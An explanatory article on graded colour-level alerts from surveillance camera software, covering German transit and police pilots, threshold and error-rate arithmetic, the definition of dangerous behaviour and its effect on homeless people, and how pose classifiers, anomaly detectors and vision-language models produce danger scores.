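# Graded danger alerts from surveillance cameras: scoring, colour levels, alarm fatigue and automatic escalation

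## What graded camera alerts are and how they work

A graded danger alert is a ranked warning that surveillance software sends to control-room staff. The software analyses live video and gives each stretch of footage a danger score, a number for how dangerous it appears. Fixed thresholds divide the scores into a few ordered levels, often shown on screen as green, yellow and red. The level determines who receives the alert and what happens next. For example, green might produce no message, yellow might prompt a request for an operator to check the video, and red might trigger a call to guards or a siren.

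Simpler systems raise a single kind of alert, with no ranking. Public-transport companies in Dortmund and Hamburg were testing such software in 2026, and their accounts describe most of the steps a graded system would also need.

### From the camera to the guard

If two men start shoving each other at the far end of a station platform, several things have to go right, in order, for a guard to reach them in response to a camera alert.

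The software can only assess what a camera has in view. In Dortmund, where the transport company DSW21 began a pilot in late August 2026, it works with seven existing cameras on the concourse above the light-rail station at the main railway station. Hamburg's underground operator, Hamburger Hochbahn, instead fitted new cameras at two stations. It reported in *Erhöhte Sicherheit am Bahnsteig* (2026) that these had considerable advantages over the existing ones, so the picture can limit what any later step achieves.

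The system then assigns a score. Stadt Dortmund's *DSW21 startet Pilotprojekt zur KI-gestützten Videobeobachtung* (2026), the city government's account, describes an on-site server with no internet connection that compares current images with stored patterns of physical fights. It compares the whole scene rather than a single movement, which should help the software cope with everyday gestures, bad light and people blocking each other from view.

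The software then applies a threshold. DSW21's staff receive a notice only if it finds a fight pattern with "high probability", which Stadt Dortmund does not quantify. A graded system would have at least two thresholds. In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 100, with yellow starting at 40 and red at 75. The first shove scores 30 and stays green. When the men grapple, the score rises to 55 and a yellow alert goes out. When one of them falls and the other kicks, the score reaches 85 and the alert turns red. The yellow alert rests on weaker evidence, but it lets an operator start watching before the kick, perhaps half a minute earlier.

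In Dortmund, an extra monitor stays black until the software finds a match, then shows the camera with the best view of the scene (Pazzini, 2026, *KI-Pilotprojekt am Hauptbahnhof*). The operator therefore doesn't have to work out which of seven pictures to watch. A graded display would add a colour, and perhaps a sound or a place in a queue.

A person then checks the alert and decides how to respond. DSW21's staff can make an announcement in the station, send service and security staff, or notify the authorities. Passing an alert on to a stronger response in this way is called escalation. A voice or siren aimed at the people on camera is called an acoustic intervention. Securiton (2023), a maker of video security systems, presents loudspeaker warnings as an addition to its alarms. Staff in Dortmund choose the response themselves, but a graded system can be set up to settle part of that choice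 in advance, for instance by sending every red alert straight to the guards.

The steps depend on one another, so their weaknesses multiply. Let the camera capture 95% of fights, the software flag 90% of those, the operator notice 90% of the alerts, judge 90% of those correctly, and guards arrive in time in 70% of the remaining cases. Then the chain as a whole works for

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48,

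or slightly under half of all fights. These figures are again invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others. With flawless software in the second step, the result would rise only to about 0.54. A maker's figure for detection is thus a figure for one link. (Fights also come to a guard's notice in other ways, through passengers who phone or staff who happen to be near, and the calculation leaves those out.)

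### Many cameras, few watchers

Operators buy such software because people cannot watch all the pictures that cameras produce. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010) is a field study of 13 British-style closed-circuit television control rooms, based on observations of and interviews with 13 managers and 38 operators. It found too many cameras, too few operators, badly configured equipment and poor recordings. Earlier researchers had identified the same failures, but control rooms had made no design improvements in the decade before the study. Equipment has changed since then, but the ratio of pictures to operators has hardly improved.

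In Bremen, heise's *Algorithms on Patrol* counts nine to eleven cameras in each tram car, and the driver may be the only member of staff on board. A tram there is almost 37 metres long, and Urban Transport Magazine's *Bremen* notes that no driver can monitor all of it at all times. AI Watch, the software used in Bremen, therefore analyses the interior footage on a computer inside the vehicle.

Even when watching a single picture, a person can easily overlook a fight in a dense crowd. DSW21 chose its concourse because large crowds gather there, for example on match days of the football club Borussia Dortmund. DSW21's *KI-gestützte Videobeobachtung* therefore lists its aims as more safety at large events and shorter response times.

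With the software, operators mostly check what it has selected instead of searching the video themselves. BHE's *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) in der Videosicherheitstechnik* (2025), a guide from the German trade association for security technology, describes the purpose of video analysis as relieving security staff and reducing the amount of data. But checking also takes time, and the same few people have to do it, so whether they get relief depends on how many alerts arrive and how many deserve attention. The guide's foreword also raises the question of whether there are enough responders for the additional call-outs, which better detection cannot resolve.

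Alert levels are meant to ration this attention. If an operator has four alerts and can look at only one, the levels show which to check first. This helps only if the levels are based on something that should determine the order.

### Confidence, severity and urgency

An alert's colour can stand for at least three quantities. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely it is that the footage shows a certain kind of event. Severity is how much harm the event would do if it were real. Urgency is how much worse the outcome becomes with each minute nobody acts.

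The Hamburg test shows how far these can come apart. Constanze Kurz (2026), in *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras*, lists the five kinds of event that the software there should recognise:

- a person in the track area
- a person lying down
- too many people on the platform
- nobody on the platform
- a physical fight

Software can be almost certain that a platform is empty, a scene with no severity at all. It may also be right that somebody is lying on the floor, but a man asleep can look much like a man whose heart has stopped. Confidence in the posture is therefore little guide to severity, and an operator has to treat the case as urgent until someone has looked. For a person on the tracks, urgency depends heavily on when the next train is due, which has to come from the timetable because the footage doesn't show it.

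Multiplying confidence by severity gives a kind of expected harm, but it can assign the same colour to alerts that call for different actions. For example, on an invented severity scale from 0 to 10, an alert with 90% confidence in a scuffle of severity 2 and one with 20% confidence in a stabbing of severity 9 both score 1.8. The scuffle needs a guard to walk over and talk to people. The possible stabbing needs someone to look at the picture immediately, because a two-second glance may remove most of the doubt, and an ambulance should already be moving if the stabbing turns out to be real.

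Dortmund's threshold, as the city describes it, applies only to the software's confidence that a fight is happening. A harmless-looking shoving match in full view could therefore pass it, while a much worse attack half hidden behind a pillar could fail. If DSW21 divided the same score into colours, red would mean "very probably a fight", but an operator might well read it as "a very dangerous fight". A display can avoid this problem by separately showing the name of the event, the software's confidence score, and how soon somebody must act, though the operator then has more to read when time is shortest.

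### Four outcomes

For any one threshold, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an alert goes out and whether something dangerous is happening.

| | Something dangerous is happening | Nothing dangerous is happening |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit (H) | False alarm (F) |
| **No alert** | Miss (M) | Correct silence (C) |

The counts in each cell give three measures. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous events that the system flags, H / (H + M). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless footage that the system flags, F / (F + C). Precision is the share of alerts that are for real danger, H / (H + F). Operators experience precision most directly, because misses and correct silences produce no alerts.

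These metrics measure different things, and a poor system can still score well on one of them. BHE asks how buyers should judge makers who promise a hit rate of 95% or even 99.9%. If "hit rate" means sensitivity, it doesn't count false alarms, so software that raised an alert for every second of footage would score 100%.

Older motion detectors compared the brightness of pixels from one image to the next, so wind in the bushes or falling snow set off a great many false alarms. BHE explains that manufacturers added sliders to set how many pixels had to differ, or for how many images in a row, before an alarm went off. Raising either threshold removes some false alarms but also causes the detector to miss some real events. Newer software has the same trade-off, however it produces its scores. For a given scoring method, raising the threshold never increases either false alarms or the number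 of real events detected.

In a graded system the exchange happens at every boundary. Imagine a test with 100 clips of fights and 900 harmless clips, in which the software gives these levels:

| Level | Fights | Harmless clips | Share of the level that shows a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Yellow | 30 | 81 | 27% |
| Green | 10 | 810 | 1% |

If only red counts as an alert, sensitivity is 60%, the false-positive rate is 1% and precision is 87%. If yellow counts as well, sensitivity rises to 90%, but the false-positive rate rises to 10% and precision falls to 50%. The same software produces both sets of figures, so a published sensitivity for a graded system means little unless the testers state the lowest level they counted as an alert. On a real platform, where fights are far rarer than one clip in ten, precision would be much lower at both levels.

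Levels also produce an error that fits none of the four cells. Suppose a stabbing appears as yellow and an operator, busy with a red alert elsewhere, opens it three minutes later. A tester who counts yellow as an alert records a hit, although for the victim the delay made it closer to a miss.

Some choices about how to count results matter as much as the software does. Continuous video has no natural units, so testers have to decide how much uneventful footage without an alert counts as one "correct silence". If a camera raises ten false alarms in a day when nothing happens, the false-positive rate is about 0.7% when the day is divided into minutes, but about 0.01% when it is divided into seconds and each false alarm fills one second. The number of false alarms per camera per day is simpler and more useful for staffing a control room. Testers also have to decide how late an alert can come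 and still count as a hit, and whether one fight on three cameras counts as one event or three.

Finally, they have to say whether the alert was meant to report an event or a danger. If the software reports a person lying down and it turns out to be a tourist asleep on a rucksack, it has recognised the event correctly but raised a false alarm about danger. A trial can therefore show excellent recognition while staff rightly complain that most alerts are useless.

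### Which systems use levels

The documented German systems for stations raise alerts without ranking them by danger.

| System | What sets off an alert | What staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| Dortmund pilot (DSW21) | A probable physical fight | One kind of notice, with a live picture |
| Hamburg pilot (Hochbahn) | Any of five kinds of event | An automatic notice, which the control centre checks |
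| Track surveillance (Securiton) | A person entering a defined zone | An immediate alarm, with a picture |

Stadt Dortmund describes a monitor that is either black or live. Even if these count as two levels, they don't show staff whether one fight looks worse than another. Hamburger Hochbahn mentions no colours or ranks, and its control centre checks every incident that comes in. The Hamburg software distinguishes kinds of event, which is not the same as grading them. If a notice names the event, an experienced operator can rank the events and will turn to a person on the tracks before an overcrowded platform. Securiton describes an even simpler rule for tracks, in which crossing from the platform into the alarm zone triggers the alarm and immediately brings up the picture in the control centre.

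Moving to green, yellow and red levels would require little change to these operators' software, because a program that already produces a probability needs only another threshold. The larger change would be to procedure, since the control room would need a rule for what staff must do after a yellow alert and enough people to do it. Even without levels, Hamburger Hochbahn expects to have to adapt its operations centre's processes and train the software further before it becomes a reliable help.

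The same colour might also mean different things at different companies. A guard who moved between two companies could find that red meant near-certainty at one and mortal danger at the other. KCS NRW, which coordinated the preparation of the Dortmund pilot, describes the market for video technology in public transport as a set of separate solutions without uniform standards in its *Sicherheitsbericht NRW 2025*.

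## Which behaviour counts as dangerous

Before a company can assign colour levels to its alerts, it must list the behaviours the software should look for, define each one precisely enough for a program to detect, rank them, and decide who should respond. The software will not raise an alert for a behaviour missing from the list, however dangerous it is.

Markus Müller leads trials of behaviour-recognition software with the police in Mannheim and Hamburg. On 1 June 2026, he told a committee of Berlin's state parliament that his system would not react to somebody walking through a pedestrian zone with a rifle at the ready (hearing transcript, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). His team currently trains it only on kicking, hitting and choking, so a graded version would leave the gunman at green. Müller wants to add the aiming of firearms next.

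The list of dangerous behaviours also depends on what a camera can see. In late October 2026, the police started a system with about 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin square with an open drug scene. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Baack and Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that the software there currently looks for movements that suggest an assault and for people lying down. Assaults made up 461 of the roughly 3,400 offences recorded at the square in 2025, or about 14%. Drug offences were more common, at 560, but the software apparently doesn't look for them, though it does look for people lying down, which is not an offence.

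### What the Berlin police asked for

The Berlin police drew up a much longer list for a second project to protect public buildings. Tests are scheduled at the Altes Stadthaus, the city hall and the Jewish Museum from December 2026 to February 2027, followed by nine months of trial operation, according to a Senate report published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. In the tender specification, Polizei Berlin (2026) asks for software that detects perimeter breaches, thrown objects, vandalism, unusual objects and conspicuous behaviour. Five of the items show how much the definitions differ.

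| Item in the tender | What software could measure | What the picture doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned object | A bag, suitcase, rucksack or fire extinguisher over 30 cm that stays in the zone for at least 30 seconds | Whether the owner is coming back |
| Entering a closed area | Whether a person crosses a line drawn on the picture | Whether the person has permission |
| Prolonged photography | How long somebody holds up a camera | Whether this is a tourist or somebody planning an attack |
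| Lingering or walking about "for no reason" | Time in view and the path taken | The reason |
| Repeated appearance | Similar clothing or a similar bag | Whether it is the same person, and why they came back |

Of these five, only the abandoned object is defined by numbers, so anyone can measure the distance and time to check whether the software followed its rule. Even so, a tourist who puts down a rucksack and steps back for 40 seconds to photograph the city hall might set off an alert.

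Software cannot measure whether someone is staying in a place "for no reason", so a programmer has to substitute something measurable, such as staying in view for more than five minutes. The operator then reads "for no reason" when the software has detected only that the person stayed that long. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* points out that the definition is left largely to the programming. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, asked the committee how software should tell such a person from somebody waiting for a bus. Software can also hardly tell a person running to catch a bus from one running away. Marx said there is no sensor for aggression or criminal intent, so the task is to recognise what behaviour means.

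"Repeated appearance" is also hard to detect reliably, because the police rule out biometric identification and the software therefore may not use faces to recognise someone it has seen before. It would have to rely on other features, such as the colours, headgear and bags that the tender requires it to classify. It could then mistake two couriers in the same company's jacket for one man who keeps coming back. Even if it recognised people correctly, those most likely to reappear would be the people who work, live or sleep nearby.

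Staff supply some of the missing context by hand. They draw zones on the picture, and the system discards events outside them. The tender also asks for an assembly mode, which an operator switches on during a demonstration. It suppresses all detections and alerts and stops the affected cameras from recording. Someone standing outside the city hall for two hours would therefore raise no alert during a protest, but might raise one the next day. An attack on the protesters would also raise no alert.

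### Putting the list in order

The tender doesn't rank alerts. Several appear side by side in a table, and staff decide which to handle first. The list marks three items as mandatory: damage to fences and gates, abandoned objects, and objects parked where they shouldn't be. Throwing stones, bottles or firebombs is not marked. The marks specify what bidders must deliver, and using them as danger levels would rank an abandoned object above a thrown firebomb.

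A graded system requires someone to rank behaviours in advance, and the order depends on the kind of harm they have in mind. A ranking by criminal law would put spraying graffiti above a man lying unconscious on the pavement, because he has committed no offence, even though he may be dying. A ranking by bodily harm would reverse that order, since graffiti injures nobody. A building owner, a transport company and an ambulance service could each defend a different ranking.

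Ranking is easier within a single kind of event. Müller told the committee that a fight escalates from shoving to the first blows, then to wild blows and kicks, until one person is on the ground and others are kicking or stamping on his head. He said the software cannot prevent the first blow, but an early alert might prevent the later stages. Few people would dispute that order, and the stages would divide naturally into yellow and red.

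However, the software recognises movements, and some dangerous movements look like harmless ones. Choking deserves a high level because it can kill within minutes. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology, studied the Hamburg police test on Hansaplatz square in 2025. Officers told his team that the software suspected choking when people hugged. They also mentioned alerts for children kicking footballs, people with prams and, apparently, people who let their legs dangle while sitting. If every suspected choking triggers a red alert, some hugs will trigger one too. Giving doubtful cases a lower level would avoid this, but it would also delay help for someone who is being strangled.

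The Hansaplatz officers had to label every alert as relevant to the police, completely irrelevant, or "technically relevant". For the last category, they had to work out what the software might have classified as an attack. Knopp recommended defining all three categories properly before using them to measure how well the software works.

### A person lying down

Someone lying on the ground may be ill, hurt, drunk or simply asleep, and the right level and response differ from case to case. One possible ranking by urgency would be:

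| Why the person is lying there | Level | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest or overdose | Red | An ambulance, and somebody nearby to start first aid |
| Injury from a fight | Red | An ambulance and the police |
| Drunkenness or exhaustion | Yellow | Somebody to check on them |
| Sleep, on a mild night | Green | None, or an offer of help |
| Sleep, in hard frost | Yellow | An outreach worker, and an ambulance if the person doesn't wake |

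Of the five cases in the table, only those involving a fight need security staff or police. The software can't tell the cases apart from the posture alone, so it has to give all five the same level unless it finds other clues, such as a sudden fall beforehand.

At Kottbusser Tor the alerts go to the police. The Berlin government, answering a question from the Green Party, described the target as "helpless persons or persons lying on the ground", which treats lying down as a sign of need. Most people who lie on the ground there are homeless, according to Baack and Schwarzbeck. A man who had been homeless for four years showed them somebody in a sleeping bag, whom the police would usually leave alone. He considered the extra attention dangerous because, in his experience, the homeless person always gets the blame when somebody calls the police.

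Teaching the software to ignore sleeping bags would spare many sleepers a visit, but it would also remove the alert for people at particular risk from cold and overdose. Masking parts of the image has a similar drawback. Müller told the committee that the system in Mannheim pixelates green spaces, where people may want to lie in the sun. With such a mask, software that detects people lying down would also miss somebody who collapsed on the grass.

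Changing the response seems more promising than changing the detection. An alert could read "person on the ground, check for breathing" and go to a first-aider or an outreach worker, with security staff called only if there are signs of violence. However, many control rooms don't have first-aiders or outreach workers to send.

### Social exclusion as a technical norm

In *KI-Pilotprojekt der Hamburger U-Bahn*, a commentary in the newspaper taz, Matthies (2026) argues that such systems turn social exclusion into a technical norm and that an algorithm has no feel for social contexts. This could happen if "person lying down" is on the list of dangerous behaviours. A guard who knows the man asleep at the end of the platform can decide to leave him alone, but the software can report him as an incident every night, and somebody has to deal with each alert.

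Knopp argued to the committee that the alerts create new categories of suspicion with no counterpart in criminal law, and that the resulting intrusions affect some groups more than others. Hansaplatz is a refuge for homeless people and other marginalised groups, who can't avoid the cameras as easily as other residents. Social workers told his team that people were staying away from the square, which made it harder to find those who needed support, although Knopp stressed that the cameras were only one of many measures there. Heise online reports a broader objection from the Chaos Computer Club, that a mathematical norm for behaviour marks any individuality in public as a potential risk.

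Oliver Türpe, the Berlin police's chief digital officer, expected that officers would mark each alert as relevant or irrelevant to operations, and that only the marked events would be used to train the software further. The software may learn to ignore sleeping people if officers mark those alerts as irrelevant, or to keep flagging them if officers routinely send a patrol and mark the alerts as relevant.

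Operators and police reply that they look for defined events, do not identify anyone and leave the decision to staff.

The first part of the reply works well for blows and kicks. Müller doubted that anyone could define "atypical" movement and said his team doesn't try. Marx agrees with him on this. But that defence of the Mannheim system counts against the Berlin tender, which includes walking about "for no reason". Definitions also protect people only if those people can read them. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung* that in August 2026 the Berlin police would not say which movement patterns the software at Kottbusser Tor would look for. Felix Ruppert, a legal scholar in Munich, objected that the law doesn't specify the behaviours, so the police could interpret them as they needed.

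Berlin's police law forbids automated biometric identification at a distance, and Müller's software converts people into stick figures, which have no skin colour, sex or religion. Marx answered that timestamps link each figure to the ordinary video, and that a stick figure still reproduces a person's gait, which can identify them. Schwarzbeck writes that the police at Kottbusser Tor keep the ordinary video for up to a month as standard, and may extract faces from it and compare them with data from the internet. In *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“* (Kurz, 2026), Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, says that the possibility of using public space anonymously is disappearing. Identity hardly matters to the complaint about exclusion, though, because a guard can wake a man and move him on without knowing his name.

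Human judgement is the strongest part of the reply. The same law bans automatically triggered official measures, and Polizei Berlin requires an operator to confirm any action. Hamburger Hochbahn's control centre similarly checks each notice. Türpe added that Berlin officers would have to give a reason for sending or not sending a patrol. An operator can stop a wrong response, but only after looking at the people flagged using the list.

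### Error rates for different groups

False alarms can affect one group more than another even if the software recognises posture equally well in both. Suppose that 1,000 travellers and 10 people sleeping rough use a station in a day. Each rough sleeper lies down once, and so does one of the travellers. The software flags 95% of people lying down in either group. On average, the rough sleepers then set off 9.5 alerts and the travellers 0.95, so about 1% of the people account for 91% of the alerts. Testers who compared only error rates per posture would miss this disparity; they would have to count alerts per person to find it.

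The software may also recognise behaviour less accurately for some people than for others. Marx warned that a dataset put together in a university computer science department would probably contain too many white people and too many men. Someone who uses crutches or has a tremor may move in ways that the training footage never included. Stick figures solve this only partly. They still show a limp, and the software has to find the body in the ordinary picture before it can draw the figure, which it might do less reliably for dark skin in poor light.

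The size of these differences in the German systems is unknown. No speaker at the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin hearing gave error rates by skin colour, disability, age or homelessness. Knopp said there was practically no information yet on the risks of discrimination against people with disabilities or mental impairments. Researchers also lacked exact figures on the number and type of false alarms at each site, so they could not independently check claims that the software doesn't discriminate. The officers' remarks about children, prams and homeless people suggest where to look for differences, but they don't include error rates for any group.

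The Berlin tender requires bidders to explain how they ensure that their algorithms don't discriminate, but the requirement doesn't specify any groups or a measure of discrimination. A direct test would compare false-positive rates between groups. Testers would need the original video or volunteers, because stick figures don't show skin colour.

They would also need a lot of footage. To measure a false-positive rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, they need

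1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500

independent harmless clips of people from the group. If wheelchair users appeared in one clip out of 200, testers would have to collect about 300,000 clips of ordinary footage to find enough of them. Inviting wheelchair users to take part in a test would be much quicker.

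## How software turns footage into a danger score

Once a company has its list of dangerous behaviours, software has to turn footage into a number. Developers mostly do this by classifying body movements, measuring how far a scene departs from its normal state, or having a general AI model rate the clip. A score of 0.8 means something different under each method.

### Classifying body poses

The stick figures in the Mannheim trial come from software by Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. According to the institute's *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy*, the program recognises people and objects, works out the position of each person's body and limbs (the "digital skeleton"), and classifies behaviour from how the skeleton moves.

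A skeleton holds far less information than a picture. Many programs use 17 joints per person, so each body becomes 34 coordinates per frame (one still image of the video). At 25 frames a second, two seconds of one person come to 1,700 numbers. These coordinates leave out a knife in the person's hand, which a separate object detector would have to find.

*From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) describes a similar system for detecting violence in public spaces. It combines a network that finds bodies and joints (YOLO-Pose), one that models their motion (MotionBERT) and one that classifies the action (ProtoGCN). A classifier of this kind typically divides a total of 1 among the actions it was trained to recognise, for example 0.80 for hitting, 0.15 for hugging and 0.05 for walking. The 0.80 measures how closely the movement resembles the training examples of hitting, compared with the other actions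 on the list. It does not measure how hard the blow was. The shares add up to 1 even if the movement fits none of the actions, so one of them can still receive a high score.

The classifier also depends on a correct skeleton. *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists what can corrupt one: people hiding each other, bodies cut off by the edge of the picture, small figures, motion blur and tracking software that confuses two people. Fights tend to produce several of these at once. If the tracker swaps two people standing a metre apart, each skeleton jumps a metre between frames, which could look like a violent movement. The paper gives uncertain joints less influence on one part of the score, which should remove some false alarms but might also lower the scores of real fights.

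### Measuring departure from normal

Developers can train anomaly detection software on footage of ordinary days, without examples of violence. The more new footage differs from those days, the higher the software scores it.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used a simple version in which the arithmetic is easy to follow. An existing image-recognition network turns every frame into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. For each new frame, the program finds the five most similar frames in the normal footage and calculates

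score = 1 − average similarity to those five frames.

Suppose a frame of ordinary commuters has an average similarity of 0.95 and therefore scores 0.05. A fight in the far corner changes only a small part of the picture, so that frame might have a similarity of 0.90 and score 0.10. A frame with a brass band crossing the platform might have a similarity of 0.70 and score 0.30. These figures are invented, but the formula can give the band a higher score than the fight.

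Other detectors apply the same idea to movement. *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn to reconstruct normal sequences of skeletons and use the reconstruction error as the score.

Rashidi's objection to all such scores is that "Rarity is not threat." The anomalies in researchers' public test sets include a bicycle on a footpath and a person running. A pickpocket who moves like everybody else threatens passengers' property but hardly looks unusual. Where people sleep on the platform every night, a man dying there might get a low score because motionless bodies are normal in the footage. A company that uses an anomaly score as a danger score has to assume that the unusual things at its station are mostly dangerous, when most of them are probably harmless.

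The score also depends on the place. Rashidi built models of normal footage from four public datasets, using four different image networks, and tested each model on its own dataset and on the others. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The average AUC was 70.4% on the dataset that supplied the normal footage and 49.9% on the others. The network with the best average on its own datasets had the worst average on the others. A second scoring formula produced almost the same drop, which suggests that the image networks caused it, not the formula. These detectors were deliberately plain, and better ones may transfer better, but a company would be unwise to assume that a model built from one station's normal footage will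 work at another.

Some anomaly detectors learn from examples of trouble. Their developers label each training video only as normal or as containing an anomaly somewhere, and the software has to find the anomaly. This saves a lot of labelling, but the software can learn the wrong thing, such as the look of footage from the cameras that happened to record crimes.

### Asking a vision-language model

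A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and produces text, so developers can describe in ordinary words what to look for and have the model rate each clip without training it further.

Several recent systems describe the footage in words, then score the description. *VADTree* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has one model describe a piece of video and a second model rate the description from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It then averages the rating with those of similar pieces from the same video. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (Dawoud and Khan, 2026) also rates descriptions, but only for selected frames. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, and even an efficient model needs hundreds of milliseconds for each, so SAAF sends the model only frames that differ from the previous frame or from the recent past. The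 frames in between mostly keep the last score, which means that a danger the selection step overlooks never reaches the model.

*QVAD* (Bekit, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adds follow-up questions. In one example, the first description mentions a person sitting on the floor with two others standing over them, and the language model rates the scene normal. It then generates a question about whether the seated person is being restrained, and changes its rating when the answer is yes. Questioning stops when the stated probability of an anomaly passes 0.7 or the program reaches its limit of turns. A harmless clip therefore goes through every round, each with a new chance of a false alarm, and one suspicious answer can be enough for the clip to be rated an anomaly.

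The meaning of a rating depends on how the question is worded. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) had models rate how "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous" a clip was on a single scale. The same number could therefore stand for a nonviolent crime, such as a shoplifter calmly leaving with a coat, or for someone in danger who has done nothing suspicious, such as a passenger who collapses.

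### Why a stated rating is a poor score

Song and Lee also identified a problem they call rank compression. Before a vision-language model gives an answer, it calculates a probability for every possible answer. Software that keeps only the most probable answer discards those probabilities. In their example, two clips both come out as "yes", although the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.56 for one and 0.94 for the other.

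The same thing happens with numbers. Take two clips that a model rates on a scale from 0 to 5:

| | Probabilities of the possible ratings | Stated rating | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 40% for 3, 30% for 2, 30% for 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Clip B | 40% for 3, 30% for 4, 30% for 5 | 3 | 3.9 |

The weighted average is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. It gives the clips different scores even though their stated ratings are the same.

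To measure how much this matters, Song and Lee calculated both scores from the same probabilities, so that nothing else could cause a difference. They used four openly available models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5. The test material was 290 videos from UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, 800 videos from XD-Violence, and two sets of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. For video, the models rated every stretch of 16 frames, using eight frames spread over a longer window of 300. The averages for UCF-Crime were:

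| Answer scale | Possible answers | AUC, stated answer | AUC, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 72.20% | 85.32% |
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 73.69% | 85.42% |
| 0 to 5, whole numbers | 6 | 79.05% | 84.76% |
| 0 to 9, whole numbers | 10 | 78.71% | 84.38% |
| 0 to 1, in tenths | 11 | 74.91% | 83.68% |
| 0 to 5, in tenths | 51 | 80.37% | 84.52% |
| 0 to 9, in tenths | 91 | 79.73% | 84.22% |

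The weighted average won in all 112 combinations of model, scale and dataset. Its mean advantage was 7.66 points on UCF-Crime, and 16.46 and 19.95 points on the two sets of product photographs. On XD-Violence, it was 10.97 points of average precision, which averages precision across successive thresholds.

The models used few of the extra values on a finer scale. With 91 possible answers, they gave only about 13.5 different ones on average across all the UCF-Crime footage. Scoring footage by the probability of "yes" to a plain yes-or-no question worked better than any stated rating on any scale.

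Most of the loss comes from ties between clips that received the same answer. When Song and Lee kept the stated answers in order and used the probabilities only to sort clips with the same answer, they recovered at least 95% of the average gap on every dataset. Even among clips that received "no", those with a higher probability of "yes" were more often anomalous. Neither rephrasing the question nor using models with up to 38 billion parameters reversed the result. Averaging neighbouring scores over time reduced the mean gap on UCF-Crime from 7.66 to 2.28 points. Drawing 256 answers at random for each clip and averaging them came close to the weighted score but took far more computation.

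The consequences for a control room are largest when false alarms have to be rare. At the best threshold Song and Lee found that flagged no more than 1% of normal frames in UCF-Crime, stated answers caught an average of 1.0% of the anomalous frames, and weighted averages caught 16.5%. A score with 13 values allows only 13 distinct thresholds. If 400 clips in an hour all receive a 7, the company can alert staff to all of them or none.

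The remedy requires the model's probabilities, which Song and Lee had because they ran open models themselves. They did not test commercial services, which may return only the finished answer. The weighted average ranks clips better, but an average of 0.8 does not mean that four out of five such clips are dangerous.

### A prompt with five bands

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PARSEE-VAD*, tested a prompt that looks much like a specification for coloured alerts. It served as a comparison for their own method, and they gave the model, Qwen3.5-9B, nine frames at a time and these instructions for a score from 0 to 100:

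| Score | Meaning in the prompt, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Clearly normal |
| 20–40 | Uncertain, more likely normal |
| 40–60 | Ambiguous |
| 60–80 | Uncertain, more likely abnormal |
| 80–100 | Clearly abnormal, with strong visible evidence |

The bands reflect confidence but not severity. "Clearly abnormal" covers dangerous, violent, destructive and "otherwise unusual" events, so the brass band could again score 95. Neighbouring bands also share end points, so a score of exactly 80 falls in two bands.

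On UCF-Crime, the generated score reached an AUC of 80.1%. Wang and colleagues then replaced the score with a choice between "normal" and "abnormal", and measured how strongly the model favoured one option over the other instead of having it write an answer. They did this twice, with the options in opposite order, and averaged the results to cancel any bias towards the option listed first or second. This raised the AUC to 84.9% on UCF-Crime, and from 88.2% to 90.3% on MSAD, another collection of surveillance videos.

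The gain on UCF-Crime is close to the 4.5 points that Song and Lee found on their 91-answer scale. Song and Lee's comparison is cleaner, because Wang and colleagues changed both the question and the way of reading the answer, and either change could have helped. Still, both groups, using different models and prompts, found that a number the model writes out ranks footage less accurately than the probabilities behind it.

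The complete PARSEE-VAD system adds questions about visible movement, force between people and damage to objects. These raised the AUC by only about 0.3 points on each dataset, to 85.1% and 90.6%, although average precision on MSAD improved by almost three points. The questions can also make the system underrate emergencies that need an ambulance. If the frames show no clear physical change, the system lowers the score and skips the more specific questions. The prompt lists "a person already lying down" and a fire already burning as examples that do not count as change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can penalise lasting hazards with little movement twice. A man who collapsed before the nine frames began would be one such case.

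They also ran the system with the same settings on a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. The extra questions lowered that model's AUC on MSAD by about one point. They concluded that fixed thresholds do not automatically suit models of different sizes, so a company that updates its model may have to set its levels again.

### When 0.8 means 80%

Staff who see "80%" beside an alert will probably take it as the chance that something is wrong. They are right only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often footage with that score is dangerous. About 80 of every 100 clips scored 80% should be dangerous. If only 50 are, the score is too high.

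A calibrated score may not be useful. If 1% of clips are dangerous and the software scores every clip 0.01, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish dangerous clips from harmless ones. Software can also rank every dangerous clip above every harmless one using scores that are meaningless as probabilities. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that ranking measures such as AUC do not test whether probabilities are reliable.

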